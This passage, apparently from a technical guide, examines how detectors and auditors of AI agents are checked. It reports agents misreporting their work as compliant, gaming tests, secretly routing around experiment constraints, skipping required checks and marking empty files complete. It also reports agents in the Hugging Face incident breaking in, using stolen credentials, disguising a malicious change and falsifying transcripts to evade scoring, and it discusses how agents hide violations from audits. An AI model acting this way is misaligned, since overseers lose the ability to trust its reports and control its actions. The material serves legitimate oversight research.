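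A human reviewer and the judge label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, the label stands. If they disagree, a more experienced reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning, and top annotators check a sample of these decisions. A disagreement can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a change to the judge. Luo and Gao also keep a fixed set of expert-approved cases to test each new release of the judge.

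Their metric is the *net detection rate*, the share of real cases that the judge catches minus its false-alarm rate. In the notation of the base-rate example, it is 1 − m − f, the divisor in the Rogan–Gladen formula. A judge that flags conversations at random scores zero, however many it flags. If the error rates stay constant, the measured change equals the true change times the net detection rate. At a net detection rate of 0.55, a ten-point fall in the failure rate would be measured as a fall of 5.5 points.

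| Audit | Agent at fault | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The judge had been in use for more than a year before auditors first measured it, and its individual parts had looked acceptable. The auditors found that it recognised the agent's failures no better than chance. By the last audit, it nearly matched the human comparison on these failures and exceeded it on missing information, though the figures have no confidence intervals.

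Luo and Gao also tracked the judge and the human reviewers continuously for four and a half months, on one agent in one region. The judge's net detection rate rose by 0.55 on failures by the agent and by 0.17 to 0.28 on three other measures. The reviewers, scored by the same auditors, improved by 0.11 to 0.16.

The results from this period do not show what caused the gains. During the same months the company revised the guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed which conversations it audited. Reviewers and judge also learned from the same corrected labels, so both may have moved towards the auditors' reading of the guidelines, including any mistakes in it. No comparable agent kept its old judge, so nobody knows how the scores would have changed without the loop. Scoring the same stored conversations with every past version of the judge, against fixed labels, would isolate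 the effect of the judge's revisions. Luo and Gao claim only that both improved together.

Over the next ten weeks, most scores stayed flat, and the judge's score on missing information fell by 0.07, about two fifths of its earlier gain. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from that point on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

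### A second judge that can only lower scores

A team can add a second judge to check the first instead of revising it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniStepBench*, which compares 42 AI models on 233 tasks. The first judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, scored 4,096 runs wholly or in part, on a scale from 0 to 1. It sometimes gave credit for work the agent had not done. In one case, a model reported no anomalies in a table, but the judge credited it with finding the two listed in the judge's scoring instructions.

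Fixed rules select runs that have a positive score but show little sign of work, based on how much text the agent wrote, whether it wrote a file, whether it used a tool, and how much text the model processed in total. The researchers do not give the cut-off values. Claude Opus 4.6, a second judge from a different model family, then reads the task, the record of the run, the final files, the scoring criteria and the first judge's reasons. It can keep the score or set it to zero.

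The rules selected 182 runs, and the second judge set the scores of 143 of them to zero. In 86 of the 143, the agent had repeated the same steps until it ran out of room. To test the correction, human experts scored 100 runs. The correction halved the average difference from their scores, from 0.098 to 0.049. The total difference over the 100 runs fell by 4.9 points, and one correction can remove at most 1 point, so the improvement came from at least five corrected runs, and possibly not many more.

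The second judge cannot raise a score that is too low. A sound run that scored 0 never reaches it. One that scored 0.3 but deserved 0.9 might reach it, but could only stay at 0.3 or drop to 0. Such errors are plausible because the first judge is instructed to be strict and to give an average acceptable result about 0.6 to 0.7. For a detector of failed runs, a high score on a failed run is a miss and a low score on a sound run is a false alarm. The second judge can therefore repair misses but not false alarms, and it adds a false alarm whenever it wrongly rejects a sound run.

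The correction can also bias the average score. Suppose that among 100 runs the first judge scores ten too high by 0.5 and five too low by 0.5, making the average score 0.025 too high. Removing all ten overestimates cuts the average size of the error from 0.075 to 0.025, but leaves the average score 0.025 too low. Liu and colleagues report only the size of the differences from the experts, not their direction, so the published figures can't be used to check for this bias. Sending a random sample of low scores to the second judge, and letting it raise them, would show how common underestimates are.

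### Thresholds that adapt to their own output

Some detectors adjust their thresholds automatically as results come in, which is useful when the system changes often. But their own decisions determine which results come in.

Suppose that in the 1,000-run example the team labels only the 65 runs with an alarm and uses the labels to adjust the threshold. The labels show 49 false alarms and no misses, because the 4 missed violations are among the runs that nobody reads. All the evidence favours a threshold that raises fewer alarms. With that threshold, the detector misses more violations, and nobody reads those runs either.

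A detector that blocks actions can drift the other way and become too strict. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which a group with little data gets a strict threshold, which blocks more of its cases, and the blocks then count as further anomalies that justify the strictness. In their calculated example of 500 loan applications, the share blocked rises from 12% to 38% for a minority group and stays at 12% for everyone else. After 300 applications the gap is already 16 percentage points but is not yet significant on a standard statistical test. They chose these numbers to illustrate the problem and have not yet evaluated RiskGate on real data.

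RiskGate's automatic controller may tighten thresholds or stop the agent, but only a human operator can loosen the thresholds. Marín and Chaudhary adopted this rule so that an attacker cannot gradually get the system to tolerate more, and they acknowledge that it can leave the system too restrictive. The rule does not prevent a feedback loop that keeps tightening the thresholds, which would then stay tight until an operator intervened.

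Labeling a random sample of all cases, whether or not the detector flagged them, breaks the first loop. If the detector blocks actions, someone also has to examine a sample of the blocked ones and judge whether they would have been harmless. Marín and Chaudhary expect labels to take hours to months to arrive when the true answer depends on a fraud investigation or a regulator's decision. A threshold that adapts faster than that is responding mostly to the detector's own earlier decisions.

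## Choosing who checks the detector

Whoever revises a detector needs someone to judge whether the revision worked, and that judgment may be wrong too. When Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard, one model checked its findings, two more models repeated that check, and the researchers confirmed the exact matches by hand. Each step could contain errors that only a further step would reveal, because a detector review can miss defects and report false ones like any other audit.

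A team can end this regress by basing a check on something other than a reviewer's opinion or by making a person accountable for the decision to stop, but not by adding reviewers.

### Where the chain of checks can stop

The chain of checkers can end at a test with a known answer. When a tester plants a failure and confirms its effect, nobody else has to agree that the detector should have raised an alarm. But the answer key may need correcting, and it covers only the failures someone thought to plant.

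Observed outcomes reveal failures that nobody anticipated. If a server stops responding or a customer returns the wrong order, something failed, even if no detector recognised it. This is why Cao and colleagues' one-line rule on success counts did much better in three tasks than the checks agents wrote for themselves. But many tasks have no outcome that a program can read, and some outcomes arrive months later.

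Fixed code gives the same verdict on the same record every time, and a person can read the code to find out why. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of an agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. A short program can repeat that comparison without interpreting the supplier's wording. But programmers make mistakes, and CORE's import rule produced 152 false findings as a result. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a program that reads its records through the same connector as the agent inherits the connector's faults. The program will also repeat the agent's errors if the same person configured the agent and wrote the program from the same misreading of the requirements.

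The checking can finally end with a person who takes responsibility. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow AI systems to gather evidence but require a named person to issue the audit opinion, with authority to withhold it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. People also make mistakes, but an organisation can ask them to explain a decision and hold them responsible for it.

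Human reviewers have limited time, however. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to find violations by firms. If there are too few people to review what the AI flags, extra monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence. The false-alarm rate then matters as much as the detection rate. In the 1,000-run example, reviewing 65 alarms at ten minutes each would take nearly eleven hours a day, with about eight of those hours spent on sound runs.

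### Letting the agent review itself

The audit agent is usually the easiest reviewer to use. It already has the records, permission to read them, and the detector's code, and it can start a review minutes after a change.

An outsider has to acquire all of this first. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the incident. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and had to ask for more data during that time. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

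Self-review can also find real faults. Newecki and Kwon found most of the detector defects they describe by examining their own tools, and Codex could recognise failures in recordings of its own programs.

One objection to using the same model as detector and reviewer is that if it misread a rule the first time, it will probably misread it again when it reviews the miss. The same objection applies to self-refinement.

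The other objection concerns incentives. A developer whose release is waiting for a clean report benefits from a lenient detector, and training may have given an agent a similar preference for finishing the task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines cheating by AI models on programming tasks, such as editing a test file against instructions. In the study, 22% of the models' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of solutions disguised code written for one special case as a general rule. Cheating disappeared in every model when one sentence in the instructions stated the norm, so a team should at least include one. But it should not treat an agent's account of its own work as the only evidence.

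### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that auditors A and B each miss 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, B also misses 20% of the violations that A missed, and both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If B tends to miss the same ones, the share is larger. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the general formula

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the auditors always miss the same cases. With ρ = 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%.

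| Correlation of misses | Both miss | Share of A's misses that B catches | Violations missed per day, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 4 |

A weaker auditor can therefore be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. An auditor that misses 40% of violations, independently of A, leaves 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, undetected. One that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with A's, leaves 12%.

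The second auditor also adds false alarms, nearly doubling the 49 a day if the two auditors err independently, but raising them only to about 72 if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5. A correlated auditor adds fewer false alarms as well as fewer catches, though it costs just as much to run.

Larger panels gain little if their members err together. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling for the number of independent opinions that n auditors are worth:

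n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the correlation between auditors is ρ = 0.5, nine auditors provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more auditors never raises that above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Guneet Kohli (2026) in which nine language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, even though they came from seven model families. This result implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges.

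The share of violations that every auditor on a large panel misses depends on why the auditors' errors are correlated. They may have a common cause, such as a hidden instruction that fools every copy of a model. If common causes alone explain the correlation in the example above, about 11.1% of violations escape every auditor, however many there are. The errors may also be correlated because some violations are harder to detect than others. If difficulty varies smoothly (following a beta distribution), three auditors all miss 8.8% of violations and nine all miss 3.7%, slightly less than two independent auditors would miss. Both explanations predict the same 12% for two auditors, so a team needs to test at least three to tell them apart. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Ghanem and Al-Bander first treated the common-cause figure as a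 floor and now call it an upper bound.

Difficulty alone can also cause people's errors to correlate. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A team can estimate the correlation between two auditors' misses by running both auditors on the same planted failures. If each misses 20 of 100, they would share about 4 misses if their misses were independent, and 12 shared misses indicate a correlation of 0.5. The team cannot do this with live records alone, because it would not know about the violations that both auditors missed.

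### Grading independence

Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is too crude for AI auditors and grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what do the auditor and the audited agent share? | Evidence: who could alter the records unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model family and version, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
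| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Only someone who fabricates a record before signing it, because an outside witness holds proof of the log |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component, or the auditor relies on fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware, which proves what code created the records |

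The overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(P, S, E), because one weakness is enough to make an audit unreliable. An auditor under the company's control may sign any opinion, an auditor that uses the same model as the agent may miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support any conclusion. If a vendor does not disclose which model and tools it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

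The example is the agent that compares orders, invoices and receipts. Four things can go wrong:

- a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that stops the agent from reporting a discrepancy;
- someone submits an invoice twice with altered payee details;
- an operator rewrites the log of discrepancies afterwards;
- the agent and its AI auditor secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

Suppose the company's internal audit team deploys a second agent to repeat the comparison, using the same model family and connectors and reading the provider's logs. The audit gets 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0, the same as if the first agent had assessed itself. The hidden instruction that fooled the first agent will probably fool the second, and neither can tell whether an operator has rewritten the log. Under the published rubric, moving the second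 agent to a different version of the model would raise the substrate grade to 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the chance that a fault the agent missed is both caught and reported. They multiply the chance that the second reviewer catches the fault by the chance that the team reports it. If the available records could not show the fault, the result is zero. When the reviewer is a second agent, they assume that the first agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause common to both agents. The second agent then catches about 10% of what the first missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it learns, so the result is 5.9%.

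| Audit | Grades (P, S, E) | Overall | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
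| Internal team, different models, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different models, hardware-backed records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |

These figures come from an analytical case in which nobody planted faults or ran agents, and Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the input values themselves. Varying those values within ranges they consider plausible changes the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%. The zeros for the two audits that rely on the provider's logs don't depend on the input values, but they rest on the assumption that such logs could never reveal the last two faults.

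Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely in what they catch. Two of the audits in the table have a grade of 1, but one would catch at least half of every kind of fault and the other would miss two kinds entirely. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to publish all three grades. They keep the minimum as the overall grade because, across all 64 combinations of grades, it overstated the modelled protection against the worst fault in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for the average.

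The model leaves out false findings, so more auditing always comes out better in it. It also leaves out faults that a human audit team would find without the second agent. The grades measure independence, not coverage. A verification provider that applied the grades to its own records had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read only part of the page, and a signed, tamper-proof record doesn't show that the whole page was read.

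The same provider gave itself a 2 for principal independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a self-awarded grade scores 0 on that same measure. They add that the proposal comes from someone with an interest in the market for audits. For both reasons, the grading needs its own outside check.

### A panel of four vendors

Calboreanu's nine-round audit used Claude models to inspect specifications that Claude had also written. To test whether other vendors' models would catch the same defects, he wrote a small specification for an invented system that sorts incoming requests, with four files and about 114 lines in total, and planted five defects in it. Four models each audited the files three times, using a seven-point checklist but no answer key.

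| Model | Defects found (five in each of three runs) | Other findings per run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 15 of 15 | 0.67 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 15 of 15 | 0 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14 of 15 | 1.33 | A data field with different names in two files, in one run |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 12 of 15 | 0 | An outdated reference to the ticket-tracking program Jira, in all three runs |

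Claude and Grok missed different defects, so the panel as a whole found all five. In a pilot, a smaller Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed the mismatched field every time. Most of the other findings were real inconsistencies that Calboreanu had not planted, so the answer key was incomplete.

Calboreanu calls the result direct evidence against shared blind spots in this document. The evidence is weak because the models rarely missed a defect. Claude missed one in 15 chances and Grok missed three. If their misses were independent, the expected number of overlaps would be about 0.2, so seeing none was likely anyway. Finding all five defects is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 45% of similar defects.

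The test also does not address the main worry about the original audit, that Claude may fail to notice the mistakes it tends to make. Calboreanu argues that shared blind spots would have led the other vendors' models to miss the same defects as Claude, but a blind spot peculiar to Claude would lead it to miss a defect that the others find. That happened once, with the mismatched field. Giving the other vendors' models the real specifications would be a more informative test, which Calboreanu did not do.

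A 114-line document is much easier to audit than the real specifications, which have 7,152 lines in eight files. The planted defects were about six times as dense as those Calboreanu had found in the real files. They also belonged to categories from the earlier audit, and the checklist came from the same audit, so the models had guidance on where to look. Calboreanu warns against extrapolating defect counts from the small document to the real specifications. His employer holds commercial licensing rights to products built on the audited system, though he reports that it had no part in the study.

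The panel shows that several vendors' models can follow the checklist and that one run of one model is not enough. A larger test would need dozens of planted defects, some outside the checklist's categories, in documents of realistic length.

### What METR learned about its analysis agents

The Hugging Face investigation relied on AI reviewers at a large scale. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They assigned most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages.

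METR reports that it could not check this work properly. Messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without much of the surrounding record, and the analysis agents' reports were long, hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors remain.

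METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it replied that the first account may have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the step and, as far as the agent proposing the change knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too. METR found no sign that either analysis agent was lying.

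In this case, a second reviewer running on the same model made things worse. This is only one example, but it shows that two reports that agree may share the same mistake. METR warns that its accounts of individual episodes may be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how impressive and coordinated they were.

METR could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had taken part in the incident, though about 95% of the agents involved were running on an unreleased OpenAI model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have noticed any. They did not compare GPT-5.6 Sol with another vendor's model on the same transcripts, so the report doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol sympathized with the agents because they were related models or because it tends to accept the claims in any transcript. Hall and Thompson left for later work the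 question of whether a model can fairly audit one from the same company.

METR had firmer evidence for some facts than its agents' judgment. It reconstructed the time of each action and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To test how complete the transcripts were, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. It had no comparable test for its account of the agents' motives.

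METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that people could not have covered this material in the time available. METR therefore had to choose between an AI-assisted investigation and a much smaller one.

The investigators were only partly independent of OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

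### Records that the agent can alter

Even an independent reviewer depends on the records. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had looked for ways to falsify theirs, and some learned to run a different command from the one a transcript appeared to show. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious experiments. It looked for subtler cases and found none, but cannot rule them out. OpenAI also reported that, before METR's copy of the message board was made, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board, so they could probably have deleted messages.

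The agents wanted to change their transcripts because they believed a scoring program would read them for signs of cheating. OpenAI had no such program. The agents cheated despite this belief, but it gave them a reason to hide the cheating.

Economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden describe this effect in a working paper of October 2026. In their model, according to Market Business News, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can break the rules and spend effort on hiding it. More frequent audits deter some violations, but they also give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide theirs. Detectors may then find fewer violations even though the problem persists.

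Rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent does not learn before acting whether it faces an audit, and the provider can set strong enough penalties. *Blindfold* (2026), a paper on keeping an agent from learning which of its runs an auditor will check, also attributes the second condition to Gans and Holden.

A simplified calculation, not taken from their paper, shows why penalties alone are not enough. Suppose a violation is worth 10 points to an agent and an auditor checks 5% of runs. If evidence always survives, a penalty above 200 points deters the agent, because 5% of 200 is 10. If the agent can erase the evidence nine times out of ten, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 points. If it can always erase the evidence without losing points, no penalty will deter it.

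Gans and Holden also suggest giving an agent credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem. In the Hugging Face case, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. An agent that earned credit for reporting that its task was impossible would have had less to gain from cheating.

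The model is theoretical and does not measure how deployed agents behave, but its conditions suggest two precautions for a team that samples live records to test its detector. The agent under audit should not be able to write to the only copy of its records or predict which runs the team will read. The same applies to the audit agent, which might otherwise alter the log of findings it discarded.

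### How human auditors are checked

Human auditors face the same regress of checkers who need checking, and their profession interrupts it with scheduled outside reviews. The standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, require every internal audit department to have an external quality assessment at least once every five years. A qualified assessor from outside the organisation carries it out, or the department may assess itself if an independent outsider validates the result.

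That arrangement keeps the advantages of self-review and limits how long its mistakes can last. For an audit agent, five years would be far too long, because a single update to the underlying model can change every verdict. Tying the outside check to changes would make more sense. The team could review its own detector after every edit, run planted failures written by someone else before each release, and bring in an outsider whenever it replaces the model or rewrites the criteria. The outsider could rerun a random sample of the team's checks and read some records the team judged sound, to test whether the team's review can be trusted.

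An outside assessment of auditors does not necessarily cover their software. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 review of the six largest audit firms by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality and five had no indicators for measuring it.

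## Turning findings into design changes under fixed limits

Once a team trusts a finding, the quickest repair is to correct the one file or run in the report. But if other files or runs share the cause, the next audit will find the same kind of failure there.

In a fuller repair, whoever handles the finding confirms it in the primary records, identifies its class of failure and chooses a change that covers the whole class. They then write a regression test that fails on the old design and passes on the new one. Finally, someone other than the person or agent that made the change confirms that the failure no longer occurs.

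### From one failure to its class

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a case in which the class took a while to emerge. The Nidus system stores a software project's requirements, design, test evidence and rules in one file. AI agents propose changes to the file, and Nidus saves a change only if the result satisfies every rule. Models from three families (Claude, Gemini and Codex) built the 100,000-line system this way under a human architect.

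In one 12-hour session, Nidus ran out of memory and crashed six times. All six crashes came from forms of the same bug, but each got its own diagnosis, fix and commit message. The next agent would have had to work out the connection again from those messages. Gorinevski therefore added a section for *lessons* to the project file. One lesson records that memory use reached 160 GB because Nidus called a logic solver once for every pairing of a feature and a rule. It also identifies the affected part of the code and the fix, which was to stop calling the solver when an agent saves a change. Agents working on that part of the code see the lesson before they write anything.

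### A rule that came from repeated rejections

Nidus automates part of the search for a class of defects. It logs every change that its rules reject, and a background process counts the rejections by type. When a count passes a set limit within a recent period, the process drafts a new rule, tries it on a copy of the project file and posts it as an open task. An agent then commits the rule, and the commit must satisfy the existing rules like any other change.

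Gorinevski describes agents that had been submitting finished features with an empty scope, so nothing linked each feature to a requirement or a file. Nidus drafted a rule that rejects any delivery without at least one requirement, one code path and one test path, and an agent committed it. Gorinevski writes that the rule closed the vulnerability permanently.

That is true only of empty scopes. A delivery can still satisfy the rule by naming a test file that checks nothing useful. Nidus has a separate defence against fabricated test evidence, which had occurred in 78 incidents. It now accepts evidence only from registered sources. A single tool runs the tests, computes a digital fingerprint of the test files and submits the result, so agents no longer report the outcome themselves, though a weak test would still pass.

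It is also unclear how much the background process contributed. Gorinevski attributes almost the same rule, requiring code paths and test paths for every delivery, to the human architect's guidance. A shared library of rules that projects can import also contains it. Without dates for the three versions, readers can't tell whether the process found anything new.

Trying a rule on the current file shows whether it would reject the project as it stands. Nidus can also run a candidate rule on earlier saved versions and label it "safe" or "over-constrained". This tests for false alarms by treating the earlier versions as sound, but some of them may contain the failures that prompted the rule. A rule against empty deliveries, for example, should reject the versions that contain them, so someone has to separate the sound versions from the faulty ones before the label means much.

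Neither of these tests measures misses. To measure them, Gorinevski removed 49 elements one at a time from a test copy of a project and recorded whether the rules rejected each removal.

| Element removed | Removals | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Link from a requirement to the design | 11 | 11 |
| Component | 6 | 6 |
| Design element | 6 | 6 |
| Requirement | 11 | 9 |
| Connector between components | 5 | 0 |
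| Rule | 10 | 0 |

The rules caught 32 of the 49 removals, or 65%. All ten rules could be removed because the test copy lacked the "immutable" mark that protects rules in the real project. Connectors had no protection, and the project later added a rule for them through Nidus's normal process. Gorinevski does not explain why the two requirements were unprotected or report repeating the test after the repair.

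The background process could not have found the connector gap, because it learns from rejections and Nidus had no rule that would reject the loss of a connector. A system that drafts rules from its own rejections can refine its existing checks, but it needs planted failures or outside reports to learn about kinds of failure it never rejects.

### Patch, rule or structure

A patch corrects one case. A rule rejects or reports every later case that meets a written condition. A structural change alters who does a step or makes the step impossible to skip.

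Written instructions alone may not be enough to make an agent follow a procedure. One agent that prepared chip designs for Gorinevski's project kept skipping the checks required before each build, and every failed build cost $100 to $150. When asked about it, the agent replied that it optimised for speed over correctness. Gorinevski turned the procedure into a chain of required evidence, and Nidus now rejects a delivery if evidence for any check is missing.

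Rules accumulate, however, and Nidus had 238 of them by the time Gorinevski measured its speed. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that develops research ideas, runs experiments and drafts papers from a short description of a topic. Its designers deliberately avoid adding an instruction for every failure, because long prompts are hard to inspect and fill up with patches for the weaknesses of current models. They prefer to revise a general standard or add a loop in which one agent checks another's work. The risk is that a general standard fails to prevent a specific mistake from recurring.

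Sun and colleagues sort 22 kinds of failure by the smallest repair that works. Three need only a change to one agent's prompt, three need a checking loop, four need a loop and a person, and twelve need a person because no prompt or loop available to the researchers fixes them. These counts come from the researchers' judgment of their own system and don't measure how often each failure occurs.

For failures that need a person, Agon's designers also ask how much work the person has to do. In the easiest cases, which make up four of the twelve failures, the person can paste in the same instruction as last time. In harder cases they have to write a new one, and in the hardest they must also watch the system to notice the problem. The designers still don't recommend adding the repeated instructions permanently, because they want to keep the prompts short. An audit team whose priority is catching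 failures would probably accept the longer prompt.

### The auditor that Agon gained

Agon's most detailed case is a robotics project to build a *router*, a program that picks one of several existing robot-control models for each task. For the first 22 iterations, a scientist agent planned the experiments and interpreted the results, and a coder agent ran them. The scientist had written in the project's notes, "A0: no audit needed." By then the project had spent $579, and 19 tests had returned success rates of zero that nobody had investigated.

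After people noticed a failure that the loop had missed, they added an auditor agent on 31 May 2026 to check the plan, the code and the results. This was a structural change, because the loop previously had no step between the coder producing output and the scientist accepting it.

The account comes from an appendix that Agon generated, which Sun and colleagues include to showcase the system. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale, an agent's account of its own work is grade 0. The account is unflattering to Agon in many places, but nobody outside the project has checked the details.

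According to the appendix, the auditor produced 105 reports over the rest of the project, and in every one it found problems that needed a response before work could continue. One plausible explanation is that the work was faulty throughout. People later found that the agents had drawn conclusions before they finished measuring the baseline, and had mixed data from incompatible versions of the experiment.

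The same record could also come from an auditor that always reports a fault, as the smaller model in Mohammadi's study nearly did. Agon's auditor, whose job was to find faults, rated 104 of its 105 reports critical, so the rating hardly distinguished one iteration from another. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to give the auditor an iteration known to be sound, and Sun and colleagues report no such test.

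The 105 reports may also cover far fewer defects, because an unrepaired defect can appear in several reports. The appendix does not count distinct defects. The record does not show how much the auditor improved the research, because nobody ran the project without it for comparison, and people changed the direction of the experiments at least eight times.

A long run of critical reports also doesn't show that an auditor misses few defects. The project required six measures to each pass a statistical threshold before the agents could start writing a paper. On 2 June, the auditor issued its only report rated below critical, which concluded that the best design had been found and that the data had passed all integrity checks. The agents then drafted a manuscript. The next morning, people found that more than thirty result files for the winning design contained only placeholders, and that none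 of the six measures had passed. The auditor had checked that the folders existed and counted the files, but it had not opened any of them.

This report is hard to reconcile with the statement that all 105 audits found problems requiring a response. The report may have raised some minor issue, but its main conclusion allowed the project to continue when it should have stopped.

The researchers then gave a single language model a copy of the files from that moment and asked it only to decide the next step. The model opened the result files and saw that the thresholds had not been met. This was one test on a case that contained a known fault, so it does not show how the model would treat a sound project. It does suggest that the agents failed because of how they divided the work and not because the fault was hard to see. Sun and colleagues identify five weaknesses in the design:

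- the auditor's verdict worked as an approval, which it was never meant to be;
- an update to the project's notes could erase human instructions without a trace;
- the scientist stopped because the auditor said the work was done, and neither checked whether it was;
- the coder marked empty files as complete;
- no agent had the job of checking whether the others had followed human instructions.

Fixing some of these defects doesn't require a language model. A few lines of code could reject a result file that contains placeholders, and a program could compare the six measures with their thresholds. The stored copy of the project can also serve as a regression test, because any new version of the auditor should reject it.

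### Confirming that a repair worked

A later episode in the same project shows why the agent that makes a repair should not also close the finding. The researchers wanted to know whether a router choosing among weaker models could beat the best single model, so the best model had to stay out of the pool. But the coder's program secretly sent uncertain cases to the best model, and for weeks the scientist reported the inflated success rates as progress.

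People noticed that the numbers were implausibly high, traced the cause and banned the practice. The coder then removed one path to the best model but left another in place. The researchers had to read the code themselves to find every path, and they discarded about ten iterations of work.

A regression test that searched the code for the first path would have passed after this incomplete repair. A better test would have run the router and failed on any call to the best model. That would have caught any path, including ones nobody had thought of.

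A list of findings should record each repair separately from its confirmation and name whoever confirmed it. Whoever confirms a repair reruns the original failure, tries new cases of the same class and repeats the older regression tests, since a fix can create new defects. A repair may stay unconfirmed even after a careful outside review. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* (October 2026), OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

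### What the agent may not change

An agent that can change its own design may also be able to change the test of whether the design works. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes one way to prevent this. Soni's program, Antahkarana, runs AI agents and controls what they can do. Before an agent can act, one component scores the action's risk. A second component, the control ring, reads the score and issues a single-use token if it allows the action. No action runs without a token.

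Every new capability in Antahkarana must pass a *release gate*, a set of tests that Soni writes before building the capability. The program reruns all earlier tests on each change. Agents therefore cannot choose the tests their own changes must pass.

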